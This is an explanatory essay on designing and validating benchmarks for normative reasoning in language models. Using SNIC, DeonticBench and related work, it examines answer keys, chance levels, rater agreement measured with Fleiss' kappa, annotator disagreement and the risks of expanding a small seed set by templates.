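# Building Benchmarks for Normative Reasoning: Expanding a Small Human-Validated Set, Designing Distractors and Measuring Difficulty

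## What a normative reasoning benchmark measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models with one another or with people. Benchmarks for normative reasoning usually test large language models, which are programs that have learned from a great deal of text to produce text of their own. They test whether a model can tell what a norm requires in a given situation. A norm is a shared expectation or rule about what people should, may or must not do. Some norms are laws, but many are not. Setman and Kelly (2020), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, give as examples the rules against theft and promise-breaking, and the rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation, which work without being written down.

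Normative reasoning questions are expensive to make because someone has to establish the right answer, and for many norms the only way is to ask people. Builders therefore often write a small set by hand, check it with people, and generate a much larger set from it. The value of the larger set depends first on what the handwritten questions measure.

### A request for a mug

*Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) introduces SNIC, a testbed for everyday norms, with a scene in a shared kitchen. Someone asks, "Can you pass me a mug?" Three mugs stand nearby, one clean and two with leftover coffee. If the speaker is serving drinks, she wants the clean mug, because people serve drinks in clean things. If she is cleaning up after an event, she wants the dirty ones. The request and the mugs are the same in both cases, but the norm that applies changes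 with the task.

A benchmark turns the scene into an item, which consists of a situation, a question about it (which mug does she mean?) and usually a set of options (here, the three mugs). The answer key is the answer scored as correct. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the key. Accuracy means little without the chance level, the accuracy that random guessing would give.

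The chance score depends on both the scene and the scoring rule. When the speaker is serving drinks, one of the three mugs is right, so guessing scores 33%. When she is cleaning up, the two dirty mugs are right. Guessing then scores 67% if the builder accepts either one. If the model must pick both and can select one or more mugs, there are seven possible answers and guessing scores 14%. An accuracy of 60% would therefore be below chance if either mug is accepted, but well above chance if both are required.

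Answer keys dominated by one answer cause a similar problem. Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) built *DeonticBench* from tax law, airline baggage policies, housing law and immigration appeals. Only 20.1% of the 6,483 usable immigration appeals they collected had succeeded, so a model that always answered "dismissed" would have been right about 80% of the time. They kept 121 successful and 121 dismissed appeals, so the same strategy would be right 50% of the time.

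### Knowing, applying and ranking

A model can get the mug example wrong for different reasons. It may lack the norm that people serve drinks in clean things. It may have the norm but fail to apply it, because it overlooks that the speaker is serving or that a particular mug has coffee in it. Or two norms may conflict. If a mug lies in pieces on the floor during the cleaning up, for example, the model has to rank the norm about clearing hazards against the norm about washing dirty things. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these failures. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call for datasets that capture the levels of competence separately: recognising the relevant norms, applying them in straightforward cases, and resolving conflicts between them.

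One way to distinguish not knowing a norm from failing to apply it is to give the model the norms and see what improves. When Abrams and colleagues added a list of norms to the prompt, average accuracy across their models rose from about 44% to about 71%. GPT-4.1 went from 60% to nearly 100%, so it could apply the norms almost every time once it had them. A 3.8-billion-parameter version of Phi-4 reached only 54%, so missing norms were evidently not its only problem. Abrams and colleagues take the average gain as a sign that models have a weak grasp of implicit norms. That is plausible, but the list also reveals what sort of question the model is facing. "Pass me a mug" is deliberately ambiguous, and a model might know that people serve drinks in clean mugs without realising that the question is testing that norm.

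In law, the norm is often in the text, and the difficulty is finding it. In DeonticBench's tax calculations, the statute averages about 6,100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the facts of the case about 83. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) instead lets models look up parts of the statutes as needed. This raised the best results on the hard items, but weaker models often did worse on the numerical tasks while using far more tokens.

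### Values and norms

Kierans and colleagues also separate two problems that moral benchmarks tend to conflate. Take a moral question *q* and a population *π*. The value problem is to predict *P*(*j* | *q*, *π*), the distribution of judgments *j* that the population would give. The norm problem replaces the population with a normative theory *T*, such as utilitarianism, and requires the model to produce a judgment *j* and a justification *r* that validly derives *j* from the principles of *T* and the morally relevant features of *q*. A model can solve either problem without solving the other. For example, it can match a population's judgments without deriving them, or validly derive a judgment from a theory that the population rejects.

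Kierans and colleagues' main example is Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of the concerns that shape people's moral intuitions, such as care and harm or fairness and cheating. Its questionnaires measure how much someone cares about harm, but people who care about harm can still disagree about a case. A utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone affected, a Kantian refuses to use a person as a mere means whatever the total harm, and a virtue ethicist asks what a compassionate person would do. Kierans and colleagues argue that the LLM Ethics Benchmark, which Jiao and colleagues published in 2025, overlooks this difference, because its definition of moral reasoning includes applying principles but its scoring follows Moral Foundations patterns.

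Some direct evidence, though from models that are now old, suggests that stated values are a poor predictor of judgments about concrete cases. Nunes and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 an abstract questionnaire about values and a set of concrete cases. According to MINT Lab's overview of the field, *Language Model Moral Competence*, the models' abstract answers accounted for 1% to 10% of the variation in their concrete judgments. For people the figure was 17% to 38%, which is not high either.

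The distinction is less clear for social norms like the one about mugs. If the key is whatever most people chose, these definitions place the item under the value problem, since the score rewards predicting a population. Yet a social norm consists largely of what a group expects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* compares a system of norms to a grammar, which determines what is acceptable in a group although nobody designed it. Asking people which mug they would pass is evidence about the norm, just as asking English speakers is evidence about whether a sentence is good English. Asking people is much weaker evidence about whether a particular lie is justified. In neither case does a matching answer show how the model reached it. A model that habitually picks the clean mug, whatever the task, gets the serving item right, so the cleaning-up item is needed to detect the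 habit.

### Where the answer key comes from

An answer key usually comes from the judgment of a majority of people, a written rule or theory, or a formal solver, and "correct" means something different in each case.

Under a majority key, the correct answer is the most common one among the people asked. That answer depends on whom the builders asked, how they worded the question and how they combined the replies. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar point out in *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey from March 2026, that combined judgments can contradict one another even when each person's judgments are consistent. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal are deciding whether to clear away a half-full mug at the end of a party. Ann thinks someone is still drinking from it and that mugs in use should be left alone, so she would leave it. Ben agrees that it is in use but sees no reason to leave such mugs alone, so he would clear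 it. Cal accepts Ann's rule but thinks the drinker has gone home, so he would clear it too. Two of the three think the mug is in use, two think mugs in use should be left alone, and two would clear this mug. If each of these judgments were an item with a majority key, a model would have to contradict itself to get all three right.

Snoswell and colleagues also raise a more basic objection, that people can reasonably disagree on most moral questions above a certain complexity, so outside extreme cases there is no single correct verdict to score against. They would rather test whether a model stays within the range of reasonable verdicts, gives adequate reasons and treats similar cases alike. Their objection is strong for dilemmas but much weaker for the clean mug example.

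When a benchmark tests a written rule, the correct answer is the one the rule prescribes for the facts. An airline's policy fixes the baggage fee, for example, and Dou and colleagues accept an answer within a dollar of it. The correct answer is less clear in immigration appeals. The answer key is what the appeals office ordered, and the builders counted a case that the office sent back for further work as a success, although nobody had yet decided it. A benchmark can also use a moral theory as its rule, but then an answer is correct only relative to that theory. Kierans and colleagues complain that no shared encoding of the main theories exists. Each team writes its own version of a theory such as consequentialism, and a model may do well on one version and badly on another.

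When a benchmark takes its answers from a formal solver, a program that works out what follows from statements in a precise language, an answer is correct if it follows from the formulas. Deontic logic, the formal theory of obligation and permission, writes O*A* for "*A* is obligatory" and P*A* for "*A* is permitted". In its standard version, O*A* implies P*A*, so anything obligatory is also permitted. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) turned eleven inference patterns from deontic logic into templates, labelled each valid or invalid, and filled them with ordinary sentences. Most of these patterns can be labelled without surveying people's opinions.

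Standard deontic logic and ordinary judgment disagree in some known cases. From "You must post the letter", the logic derives "You must post the letter or burn it", which sounds wrong (this is Ross's paradox). The step from "You may eat an apple or a banana" to "You may eat an apple" sounds fine but is invalid in the same logic. Ozeki and colleagues followed ordinary judgment in both cases, so part of their answer key rests on human intuition. Ambiguous wording can also distort scores. One item asks whether "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health". The keyed answer is "valid", because obligation implies permission. GPT-4o answered that it does not follow because "can choose to" suggests that the matter is optional, which is a reasonable reading of the English but counts as an error.

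A solver may check the answer key rather than supply it. In DeonticBench, each item already had a label from another source, and a language model translated the rule and case into a program in Prolog, a language for logical rules. The builders kept the program only if it ran and its result matched the label, and they dropped the item after two failed attempts. A match showed that the label could be derived from some formal reading of the rule.

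An arithmetic problem such as 17 × 23 contains everything needed to solve it, and anyone who multiplies correctly gets 391. The mug item does not state its norm. Someone has to supply the norm, decide whether a mug with a dried ring of coffee counts as dirty, and rank the norm against any others that apply, and sensible people may differ at each step. Calculating a baggage fee is close to arithmetic because the airline has already made most of these decisions. A benchmark builder can do the same for mugs by writing down "when serving, choose the clean one" and having a program apply it to a thousand kitchens. The program will apply the rule without error, but its output shows only that the thousand answers follow from the rule, not that people in those kitchens would agree with them.

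### What the existing datasets look like

Snoswell and colleagues searched for papers from 2020 onwards that tested the ethical competence of language models, and found 69. The number of such papers had been doubling roughly every 14 months. The table gives some of their counts, and a paper can be counted in more than one row.

| Feature of the evaluation | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Fixed set of test cases | 66 |
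| Artificial dilemmas | 37 |
| Staged everyday scenarios | 24 |
| Cases from real-world sources | 14 |
| Verdicts compared with a "ground truth" | 52 |
| Consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
| Quality of the model's reasoning | 27 |
| Reasonableness of the verdict | 10 |

The fixed sets range from 8 vignettes in medical ethics to more than 97,000 variants of the trolley problem, the thought experiment about diverting a runaway tram towards fewer people. So size says very little about variety: the largest collection in the survey is a single dilemma many times over. All but one of the papers score verdicts, and three quarters compare them with a reference answer, whether from crowd workers or from experts. Only ten ask whether a verdict is reasonable. (Snoswell and colleagues later describe that question as "still untouched", which is hard to square with the ten.)

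Their sharpest criticism is that in almost every dataset the author has already picked out the morally relevant facts and left out the rest. The mug scene does this too. It describes the mugs as clean or dirty but leaves out other details found in a real kitchen, such as the mugs' colours, their handles and whatever else is on the counter. Success on such items shows that a model can reason from the relevant facts once somebody has selected them.

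The survey's searches ended in July 2025 and excluded papers that focused narrowly on alignment or on a model's moral and cultural identity. Its counts describe tests of moral judgment and are not a census of benchmarks on tax law or deontic logic.

### Why builders expand small sets

Benchmark builders expand small human-validated sets partly because expert work is expensive. MoReBench, a benchmark of moral reasoning, has 1,000 scenarios, for which experts wrote 23,018 scoring criteria, about 23 for each. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) say in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* that their benchmark covers only three encyclopedia articles because their capacity for expert review was limited. Broad coverage also takes many items. Testing ten norms in ten settings, with ten items for each pairing, already takes 1,000 items, and ten norms are a tiny part of what any adult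 knows about behaving in company. Expansion also lets a builder change one thing at a time. Ozeki and colleagues filled the same logical patterns with content that agreed with common sense ("It is not obligatory to eat breakfast"), content that conflicted with it ("It is not obligatory to care for your children") and nonsense words. GPT-4o scored 94% on the content that agreed with common sense and 72% on the content that conflicted with it. Since the patterns were the same, the content probably explains the difference. Comparisons like this are hard to get from items that people wrote independently, because those items differ in many ways at once. Controlled expansion makes them easier, because the builder starts from handwritten seed items and generates variants by stated changes whose effect on the answer key is known, or at least assumed, in advance.

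## Writing and validating the seed set

SNIC began as 120 scenes that Abrams and colleagues wrote by hand. Every generated item takes its answer key from one of these scenes, so a wrong key in one seed scene produces many wrong variants. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) looked for wrong keys in seven benchmarks by comparing the answers of 114 models. One recurring cause was that builders of later benchmarks treated the original labels as correct and copied mistakes from a source dataset, sometimes into many generated variants.

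### Ambiguous words, one norm

Abrams and colleagues set two requirements for a scene: the speaker's words must fit more than one object, and working out which one the speaker means must depend on a social norm. "Pass me the clean mug" fails the first requirement because a model can answer it by matching words. Asking for a mug when all the mugs are alike fails the second because no norm favours any of them.

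In one of their scenes, a robot is helping a human cook in a kitchen, and the human says, "hand me the spatula." The robot detects seven objects, three of them spatulas: a dirty communal one on the counter, a clean one on the counter that belongs to the speaker, and a dirty one in the sink that also belongs to the speaker. The other four are a clean spoon, fork, towel and bowl. The expected answer is the clean spatula, because people should cook with clean tools.

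The scene meets both requirements, but someone could choose the right answer without using the norm. Someone who ignored dirt could reason that the speaker wants their own spatula and that the one on the counter is easier to reach, and would pick the same object. If all three spatulas were communal and lay on the counter, they would differ only in cleanliness.

A vote for the expected object therefore doesn't show which norm produced it. Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, found the same problem when comparing people with models on 500 moral judgments. The models often matched the majority label but gave different reasons for it, such as harm where people had cited something else. SNIC's participants also had to write down their reasons, which helps identify the norm. One wrote that "you should always serve with a clean utensil", which is the intended norm. Another chose a dictionary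 in a library scene, assuming the task was to tidy the books, and added that the students were probably near their notebooks and shouldn't be bothered. The added reason relies on a second norm, about leaving other people's things alone.

### What 210 people chose

Abrams and colleagues recruited 210 participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Each participant read six scenes in random order, ticked the object or objects that the speaker meant, and typed a reason. The study took about five minutes, or 50 seconds per scene. Abrams and colleagues report 9 to 10 judgments per scene, but some scenes had fewer, since two of the scenes they kept have 17 responses in total.

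They sorted the responses into three kinds. In a full match, the participant ticked only the expected object. In a partial match, the participant ticked it along with other objects. In a no match, the participant did not tick it. The table gives the results for the 51 scenes they kept, grouped into seven norms and two conflicts between norms. The last row comes from converting the percentages back into response counts and adding them up.

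| Norm or conflict | Scenes | Responses | Full match | Partial match | No match | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm 1: serve with clean kitchen items | 16 | 145 | 58.6% | 33.1% | 8.3% | 0.215 |
| Norm 2: when cleaning, clean what is dirty | 10 | 88 | 48.9% | 34.1% | 17.0% | 0.166 |
| Norm 3: cook with clean tools | 6 | 57 | 57.9% | 24.6% | 17.5% | 0.073 |
| Norm 4: don't serve with decorative items | 2 | 17 | 52.9% | 29.4% | 17.6% | −0.113 |
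| Norm 5: don't clean what someone is using | 2 | 17 | 64.7% | 23.5% | 11.8% | −0.112 |
| Norm 6: when cleaning, deal with hazards first | 4 | 35 | 37.1% | 42.9% | 20.0% | 0.033 |
| Norm 7: in general, deal with hazards first | 3 | 29 | 41.4% | 34.5% | 24.1% | −0.074 |
| Conflict 1: when tidying, hazards before dirty items | 3 | 27 | 37.0% | 44.4% | 18.5% | −0.058 |
| Conflict 2: when tidying a library, dirty items on the floor before books and other objects | 5 | 45 | 31.1% | 40.0% | 28.9% | −0.013 |
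| All | 51 | 460 | 50% | 34% | 16% | |

Of the 460 responses to the retained scenes, 230 (half) matched the answer key exactly, choosing only the expected object. Another 156 chose it along with other objects, and 74 left it out.

The results support the claim that norms affect what people take a speaker to mean. When the task was serving, 92% of responses included the clean item that Norm 1 predicts, and when it was cleaning, 83% included the dirty item that Norm 2 predicts. A general preference for clean things couldn't produce both results. The evidence would be stronger if the same objects had appeared under both tasks and the analysis had included the rejected scenes.

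SNIC's answer key has the least human support in the four categories about what to deal with first (Norms 6 and 7 and both conflicts), which are arguably the most interesting part of the benchmark. In these categories, 36% of responses chose only the expected object, compared with 56% in the other five.

The partial matches are hard to interpret. Participants could tick several objects, so someone who ticked the clean spatula and a dirty one may have meant that either would do, that the speaker wanted both, or that they couldn't tell. Abrams and colleagues count partial matches as evidence that the norm still influenced the choice. That is fair when someone ticks two objects out of seven, but someone who ticks every spatula in the scene has given no evidence that the norm influenced them.

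### How 120 scenes became 51

Abrams and colleagues designed their 120 scenes around particular norms, but the object they expected to win received the most votes, or tied for the most, in only 51. They kept only those scenes.

With so few votes per scene, the filter is also easy to pass by luck. If two objects are equally plausible and each participant picks one at random, the expected object wins half the time with nine votes, and wins or ties 62% of the time with ten. If three objects are equally plausible, it wins or ties about 42% of the time with nine votes and 39% with ten.

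SNIC's pass rate of 42.5% is low next to those numbers, but chance can't explain the whole result. If participants had picked at random among three objects, the expected one would have received about 47% of the votes on the scenes that passed. In SNIC, 84% of responses included it. Participants could tick several objects, which raises that figure, but with partial matches left out, 76% of the remaining 304 responses were for the expected object alone. In most of the retained scenes, a real majority probably favors the expected object.

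We can be much less confident about any single scene. Suppose 40% of people would choose the expected object and the other 60% would all choose one rival. With nine votes, the scene would still pass 27% of the time. If the percentages were reversed, it would fail equally often, so the filter also throws away good scenes. Letting participants tick several objects loosens the test further. If all nine ticked every mug, and each tick counted as a vote, the expected mug would tie for first and the scene would pass, even though nobody chose only that mug.

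A larger sample would reduce the luck, but it wouldn't fix the filter's other problem. Abrams and colleagues chose the expected answers themselves and dropped every scene in which participants preferred a different one, with no way to change an answer in light of the responses. The fraction of scenes kept, 51 out of 120, is therefore a more informative measure of how well the builders predicted other people's judgments than the match rates on those 51, which exclude the scenes where participants disagreed.

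Those match rates are also too high, because the same votes were used to select the scenes and to measure agreement on them. If a scene passed because its voters happened to agree with the key, those votes also raise the match rate. A new group of participants would probably agree with the key less often. Splitting the responses in advance, then using one half to select scenes and the other to measure agreement, would avoid this bias, though five votes per scene is very few for either purpose.

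The filter also left the norms unevenly covered. Norms 1 to 3, which are all about clean and dirty things, account for 32 of the 51 scenes. Norms 4 and 5 have two scenes each. SNIC's expanded set has 1,000 items for every category, so its 1,000 items about decorative objects are based on the judgments in 17 responses.

A builder can instead let the raters set the answer key. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* for STAR, a set of 2,262 everyday requests for advice with two possible actions each. A language model wrote each scenario to fit a provisional answer, which served only to vary the scenarios. Ten people then judged which action was preferable, and their choices became the key. To test whether models tend to choose the same actions as people, Taubenfeld and colleagues used only scenarios where at least 80% of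 the raters agreed. If ten raters chose at random, at least eight would pick the same action about 11% of the time.

Taubenfeld and colleagues had three other people review each scenario to confirm that it tested the statement it came from, and these validators rejected 8% of the scenarios. To check that the validators were paying attention, the researchers shuffled the statements for 100 items so that they no longer matched the scenarios, and the rejection rate rose to 87%. A similar check for SNIC would keep the objects in a scene but change "serving" to "cleaning", which should change participants' answers.

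### What Fleiss' kappa measures

The last column of the table gives Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of agreement among several raters. It corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance. Suppose *n* raters each sort *N* items into categories, and *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of raters who put item *i* in category *j*. The formula, which *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) gives in full, has three parts:

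*P*ₒ = (1/*N*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *n*ᵢⱼ(*n*ᵢⱼ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

*P*ₑ = Σⱼ *p*ⱼ², where *p*ⱼ is the share of all ratings that fall in category *j*

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement, the share of pairs of raters who gave the same item the same label. *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if raters assigned labels at random in their overall proportions. Kappa is 1 when raters agree on every item, provided they use more than one label across the set, and 0 when observed agreement equals the agreement expected by chance.

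High agreement can still produce a negative kappa. Suppose ten raters answer yes or no, and on every item nine say yes and one says no. Ten raters form 45 pairs, of which 36 agree, so the observed agreement *P*ₒ is 0.8. Since 90% of all ratings are yes, the expected chance agreement *P*ₑ is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or −0.11.

Now suppose nine raters say yes on half the items and nine say no on the other half. *P*ₒ is still 0.8, but the labels now divide evenly between yes and no, so *P*ₑ falls to 0.5 and kappa rises to 0.6. The raters agree as much as before, but kappa is higher because their answers now distinguish some items from others.

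This happens in real data too. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which evaluates summaries of legal reasoning, reports a weighted kappa of −0.11 on a measure where raters gave exactly the same score 78.6% of the time. Statisticians disagree about whether this is a fault in kappa. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023), Gwet objects that the formula treats all ratings as if they were made at random, while Kraemer and colleagues reply that reliability is hard to achieve when the items are nearly all alike. Gwet's alternative, AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.76 for the example with nine yeses on every item.

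SNIC's kappa values run from −0.113 to 0.215. These are very poor by the usual rules of thumb, but their meaning depends on what Abrams and colleagues calculated, which their paper describes in two ways. The text describes a binary code, which is 1 if the participant ticked the expected object and 0 if not. With that code, SNIC closely resembles the first worked example. The expected code is 1 in every scene, the filter removed the scenes where the expected object had weak support, and 84% of the remaining codes are 1, so kappa would be near zero even if participants agreed well. For Norm 4, 14 of the 17 responses included the expected object, but kappa is −0.113.

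The table's caption describes agreement on "exact referent strings", meaning the particular object or objects each participant named. By this definition, someone who ticks only the clean mug disagrees with someone who ticks the clean mug and a dirty one. The low values would then partly reflect real differences between participants' answers.

The published figures don't establish which description is right. For Norm 5, 15 of the 17 responses included the expected object. If one scene had nine responses and the other eight, the lowest kappa the binary code can give is about −0.13, and no combination of responses gives the reported −0.112, so the text's description doesn't seem to fit there. The unequal numbers are also a problem because Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of ratings for every item, as James (2026) points out in *Counting on Consensus*. *Measuring agreement among several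 raters* proposes a generalised kappa for raters who can choose more than one category, which would suit SNIC's tick boxes better.

Abrams and colleagues take the lower kappas for Norms 6 and 7 as a sign that people understand those norms in more varied ways. They may well be right, but the full-match rates are better evidence for this than the kappas. Norm 5 has the highest full-match rate in the table, 64.7%, but nearly the lowest kappa. Even a perfect kappa would show only that participants were consistent, and James notes that raters can agree closely because they all follow the same oversimplified instructions.

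### When people disagree

Half of the responses to SNIC's retained scenes were something other than the expected object alone. Benchmark builders can remove such disagreement as noise or record it in the answer key as a fact about the norm.

The noise view goes back at least to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 introduced a method for estimating the true label and each rater's reliability together. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes their approach as treating disagreement as a nuisance. For benchmarks, the best argument on this side is that ambiguous items hide real failures. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) inspected questions from fifteen older benchmarks and removed the ambiguous and badly written ones, so that every remaining error would come from the model. One of the fifteen was the Winograd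 Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to and is a close relative of SNIC's task. They removed only five of its 200 questions. Most of the models they tested then failed an easy question that asks what "it" refers to when someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it got full of ink". In a noisier benchmark, people could have attributed that failure to the question.

Land and Bikel likewise think items without a stable best answer are poor for benchmarks, because benchmarks rank models by treating each label as the truth. They accept that such items can be useful for training, where noise averages out over many examples.

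Some disagreement is certainly noise, because people don't always agree with themselves. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports studies in which participants attended ten sessions over two weeks and answered the same questions about who should receive a kidney. According to *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), 10% to 18% of answers to some of the repeated questions differed from the participant's usual choice, and the rate seemed to be higher for choices that participants found difficult.

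That gives a rough idea of how much disagreement could come from noise. If everyone held the same settled view but departed from it 15% of the time, ten raters would split evenly or favour the wrong answer only about 1% of the time. Noise of this size could account for the 16% of SNIC responses that left out the expected object, if people make errors as often when choosing a mug as when allocating a kidney. It is a poor explanation for the 34% in which people deliberately ticked additional objects.

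The other view is that a split vote can be the correct description of a norm. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum, with 51,776 judgments of whether the person had acted acceptably, and kept the full distribution of judgments for each. They then compared the share of people who said "acceptable" with the share of a model's repeated answers that did. The best single models differed from people by 25 percentage points on average, and by about 34 points on the most divided dilemmas. On dilemmas where people nearly all agreed, the models matched them well. (Some of the gap may come from the method. The Reddit users judged the original posts, while the models saw retellings that GPT-4o-mini had written.)

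STAR shows a similar pattern. Even where people were split about evenly, a model's repeated answers agreed with one another more than 90% of the time on average. If builders discard every item on which people disagree, they discard the items on which models differ most from people. The resulting benchmark is cleaner, but it may make the models look better than they are.

Annotators sometimes disagree because one of them lacks a fact, not because the norm is contested. *NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) collected 155,000 norms tied to particular situations, and independent evaluators judged only 55% of the sampled annotations fully correct by majority vote. In one case, an annotator who apparently knew the Cambodian New Year marked honouring one's ancestors as normal on that day, while another who didn't know the custom marked it as unexpected. An answer key that recorded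 this as a 50–50 split would wrongly present the Cambodian norm as contested.

The builder needs to know why people disagree before deciding what to do about it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a statistical model that separates four causes of disagreement: different interpretations of the question, items that are hard for everyone, stable habits of individual raters, and momentary slips. Separating them requires more than one vote per person per scene. A builder can ask the same people again to estimate how much of the disagreement comes from slips, or add a missing detail to the scene and see whether the split disappears. If it persists, and the same people stay on the same sides across similar scenes, the norm is probably contested.

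SNIC's study didn't include repeated questions, but some of its written reasons indicate that participants were unsure what the speaker was doing. Two of the four that Abrams and colleagues quote begin with "if", as in "If it's a cleaning task". The remedy for such scenes is to rewrite them, because dropping them or recording the disagreement wouldn't deal with the cause.

Where the norm really is contested, the builder can use a graded key, which records the share of people who chose each answer. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* describes one way to score against such a key, called soft accuracy, which measures the overlap between the model's distribution of answers and people's. The overlap is the sum, across all answers, of the smaller of the model's share and people's share. Suppose 60% of people would pass the clean mug and 40% the dirty one. A model that always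 picks the clean mug scores 0.6, one that always picks the dirty mug scores 0.4, and one that divides its answers 60–40 scores 1. A key that accepts only the clean mug would give the same three models 1, 0 and 0.6.

A graded key is better suited to asking a model what people would expect than what it should do. A robot has to hand over one mug, and people wouldn't want it to choose the less popular one 40% of the time just to be representative. Taubenfeld and colleagues make a similar point about advice. They use the human distribution to diagnose models and don't claim that an assistant should sample its answers from it.

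A benchmark can use different kinds of answer key for different items. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) recommends scoring agreed and disputed items separately, and STAR in effect does this by applying its 80% threshold for one analysis and keeping the distributions for another. In SNIC, a scene where eight or nine people out of ten chose only the clean mug could keep its single answer. The conflict scenes, where only about a third of responses were the expected object alone, would need rewriting or a graded key before anyone used them to mark a model wrong.

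## Expanding the set by rules

Abrams and colleagues used a program to turn their 51 retained scenes into 9,000 items. Once they had written its rules, each further item took almost no effort to produce.

### A scene from a template

The program produced 1,000 items for each of SNIC's nine categories by filling in templates. Each template is a text with slots for a setting, a task, a row of objects with their properties, and a request.

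One generated scene is based on the norm of cooking with clean tools. Jordan is cooking in a kitchen, and Taylor is standing next to a calculator, a clean mug, a dirty mug, a pen, another dirty mug and a notebook. Jordan asks Taylor for "the mug". Under the norm, the correct answer is the clean mug.

The program also writes every scene as a list of facts in Prolog, the language for logical rules. The clean mug becomes obj2, with the facts `property(obj2, mug)` and `property(obj2, clean)`, and the dirty mugs become obj3 and obj5. The numbers let a model pick out one of two identical mugs, which is awkward in English. But the list contains no norm. A solver that had only these facts could not work out which mug Jordan wants, because nothing in them connects cooking with cleanliness. Someone would have to add a rule such as

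`wanted(X) :- task(cooking), property(X, mug), property(X, clean).`

This means X is wanted if the task is cooking and X is a clean mug. With that line, a solver would return obj2. SNIC's answer key comes from the template instead, so the logical description restates the scene but doesn't support the answer.

Templates produce variety quickly. SNIC uses 46 kinds of object, and each scene has between five and eight objects. Suppose a scene has one clean mug, two dirty mugs and three unrelated objects of different kinds. There are 14,190 ways to choose the unrelated objects from the other 45 kinds. With six possible settings, that makes 85,140 scenes, and replacing the mugs with plates would add more.

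In the published counts, exactly 1,000 scenes take place in a library, so the generator apparently uses that setting only for the conflict about tidying a library. It spreads the other eight categories over kitchens, restaurants, dining rooms, living rooms, gardens and banquet halls. The speaker names a kind of object in 5,000 items, as Jordan does, and says "pick it up" in the other 4,000, where "it" could be anything in the scene.

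The task counts are odder, because 4,000 of the 8,000 scenes for which Abrams and colleagues list tasks are cleaning scenes, although only three of the nine categories are defined as cleaning tasks. The round percentages suggest one task per category, so a fourth category probably uses cleaning too. It may be Norm 7, which puts hazards first "in general". If so, the benchmark tests the general norm only during cleaning, where Norm 6 already covers it. If it isn't Norm 7, the generator has probably turned one of the tidying conflicts into a cleaning scene.

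### The argument for a key by construction

Nobody asked people about the 9,000 generated items. Abrams and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the correct answers are established "by construction". Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People validated the answer key of the seed scene.
2. The generator changes only non-essential elements of the scene.
3. Changing non-essential elements leaves the answer as it was.
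4. Therefore, the answer key of the generated scene is correct.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows, and the builder gets thousands of correct keys for the price of 51.

The first premise is only weakly true, since half of the responses to the retained scenes were something other than the expected object alone. It also covers less than the generator needs, because a vote for the clean spatula supports only one answer in one scene. To generate the mug scene, the builder has to assume that people chose the spatula because cooks should use clean tools, and that they would extend the same norm to mugs. An experiment in *Social Norms Guide Reference Resolution* (Abrams and Scheutz, 2022) gives the general idea some support. It showed that the norms of a context influence which object people take a request to mean, but that doesn't establish which norm people were following in a particular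 scene.

The second premise looks doubtful because the spatula scene and Jordan's share only the kitchen, the cooking task and the contrast between clean and dirty. Jordan's scene has a second person instead of the robot, and it doesn't give each object an owner and a place, such as the counter or the sink.

Some of these changes improve the item, because Jordan's mugs differ only in cleanliness, whereas the clean spatula also belonged to the speaker. But ownership was an essential element, since Abrams and colleagues list a norm against touching other people's things among those the dataset is meant to emphasise.

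Changing the spatula to a mug also matters, because a mug usually isn't a cooking tool. If Jordan wants to measure flour or pour a coffee, the clean mug is still right, though for coffee the norm is about drinking rather than cooking. If Jordan wants back the mug they were drinking from a minute ago, the right answer is a dirty mug.

The third premise depends on what "non-essential" means. If it means "having no effect on the answer", the third premise is true by definition, but the second becomes an unchecked claim about what the norm requires in each generated scene. If it means "on the builder's list of things to vary", such as kinds of object and settings, anyone can check the second premise by reading the program, but the third becomes a prediction about how people would judge thousands of scenes they never saw. Either way, the argument needs a normative judgment that the seed study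 didn't supply.

The one example Abrams and colleagues give of a non-essential change is replacing one kind of object with another while preserving properties such as "dirty" or "clean". (Elsewhere they say that the program also varies properties, perhaps meaning those of the other objects in the scene.) In effect, they ask the reader to accept a judgment about a whole slot instead of a judgment about each item. This would still greatly reduce the work of review, since someone could review 46 kinds of object in an afternoon. But a norm can hold for each value of each slot separately and fail for a combination of values.

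### Norms that new facts can cancel

In classical logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, a property called monotonicity. Everyday norms lack this property because they are defeasible. A norm that applies to a situation as described can stop applying when someone adds a fact.

Ziems and colleagues give the example that it is usually fine to drink soda while working, and usually fine for a waiter to drink soda, but not fine for a waiter to drink soda while working. A builder who approved "waiter" and "at work" separately would have approved the combination without looking at it. SNIC's 46 kinds of object, seven settings and four tasks allow 1,288 combinations, even if each scene contained only one kind of object.

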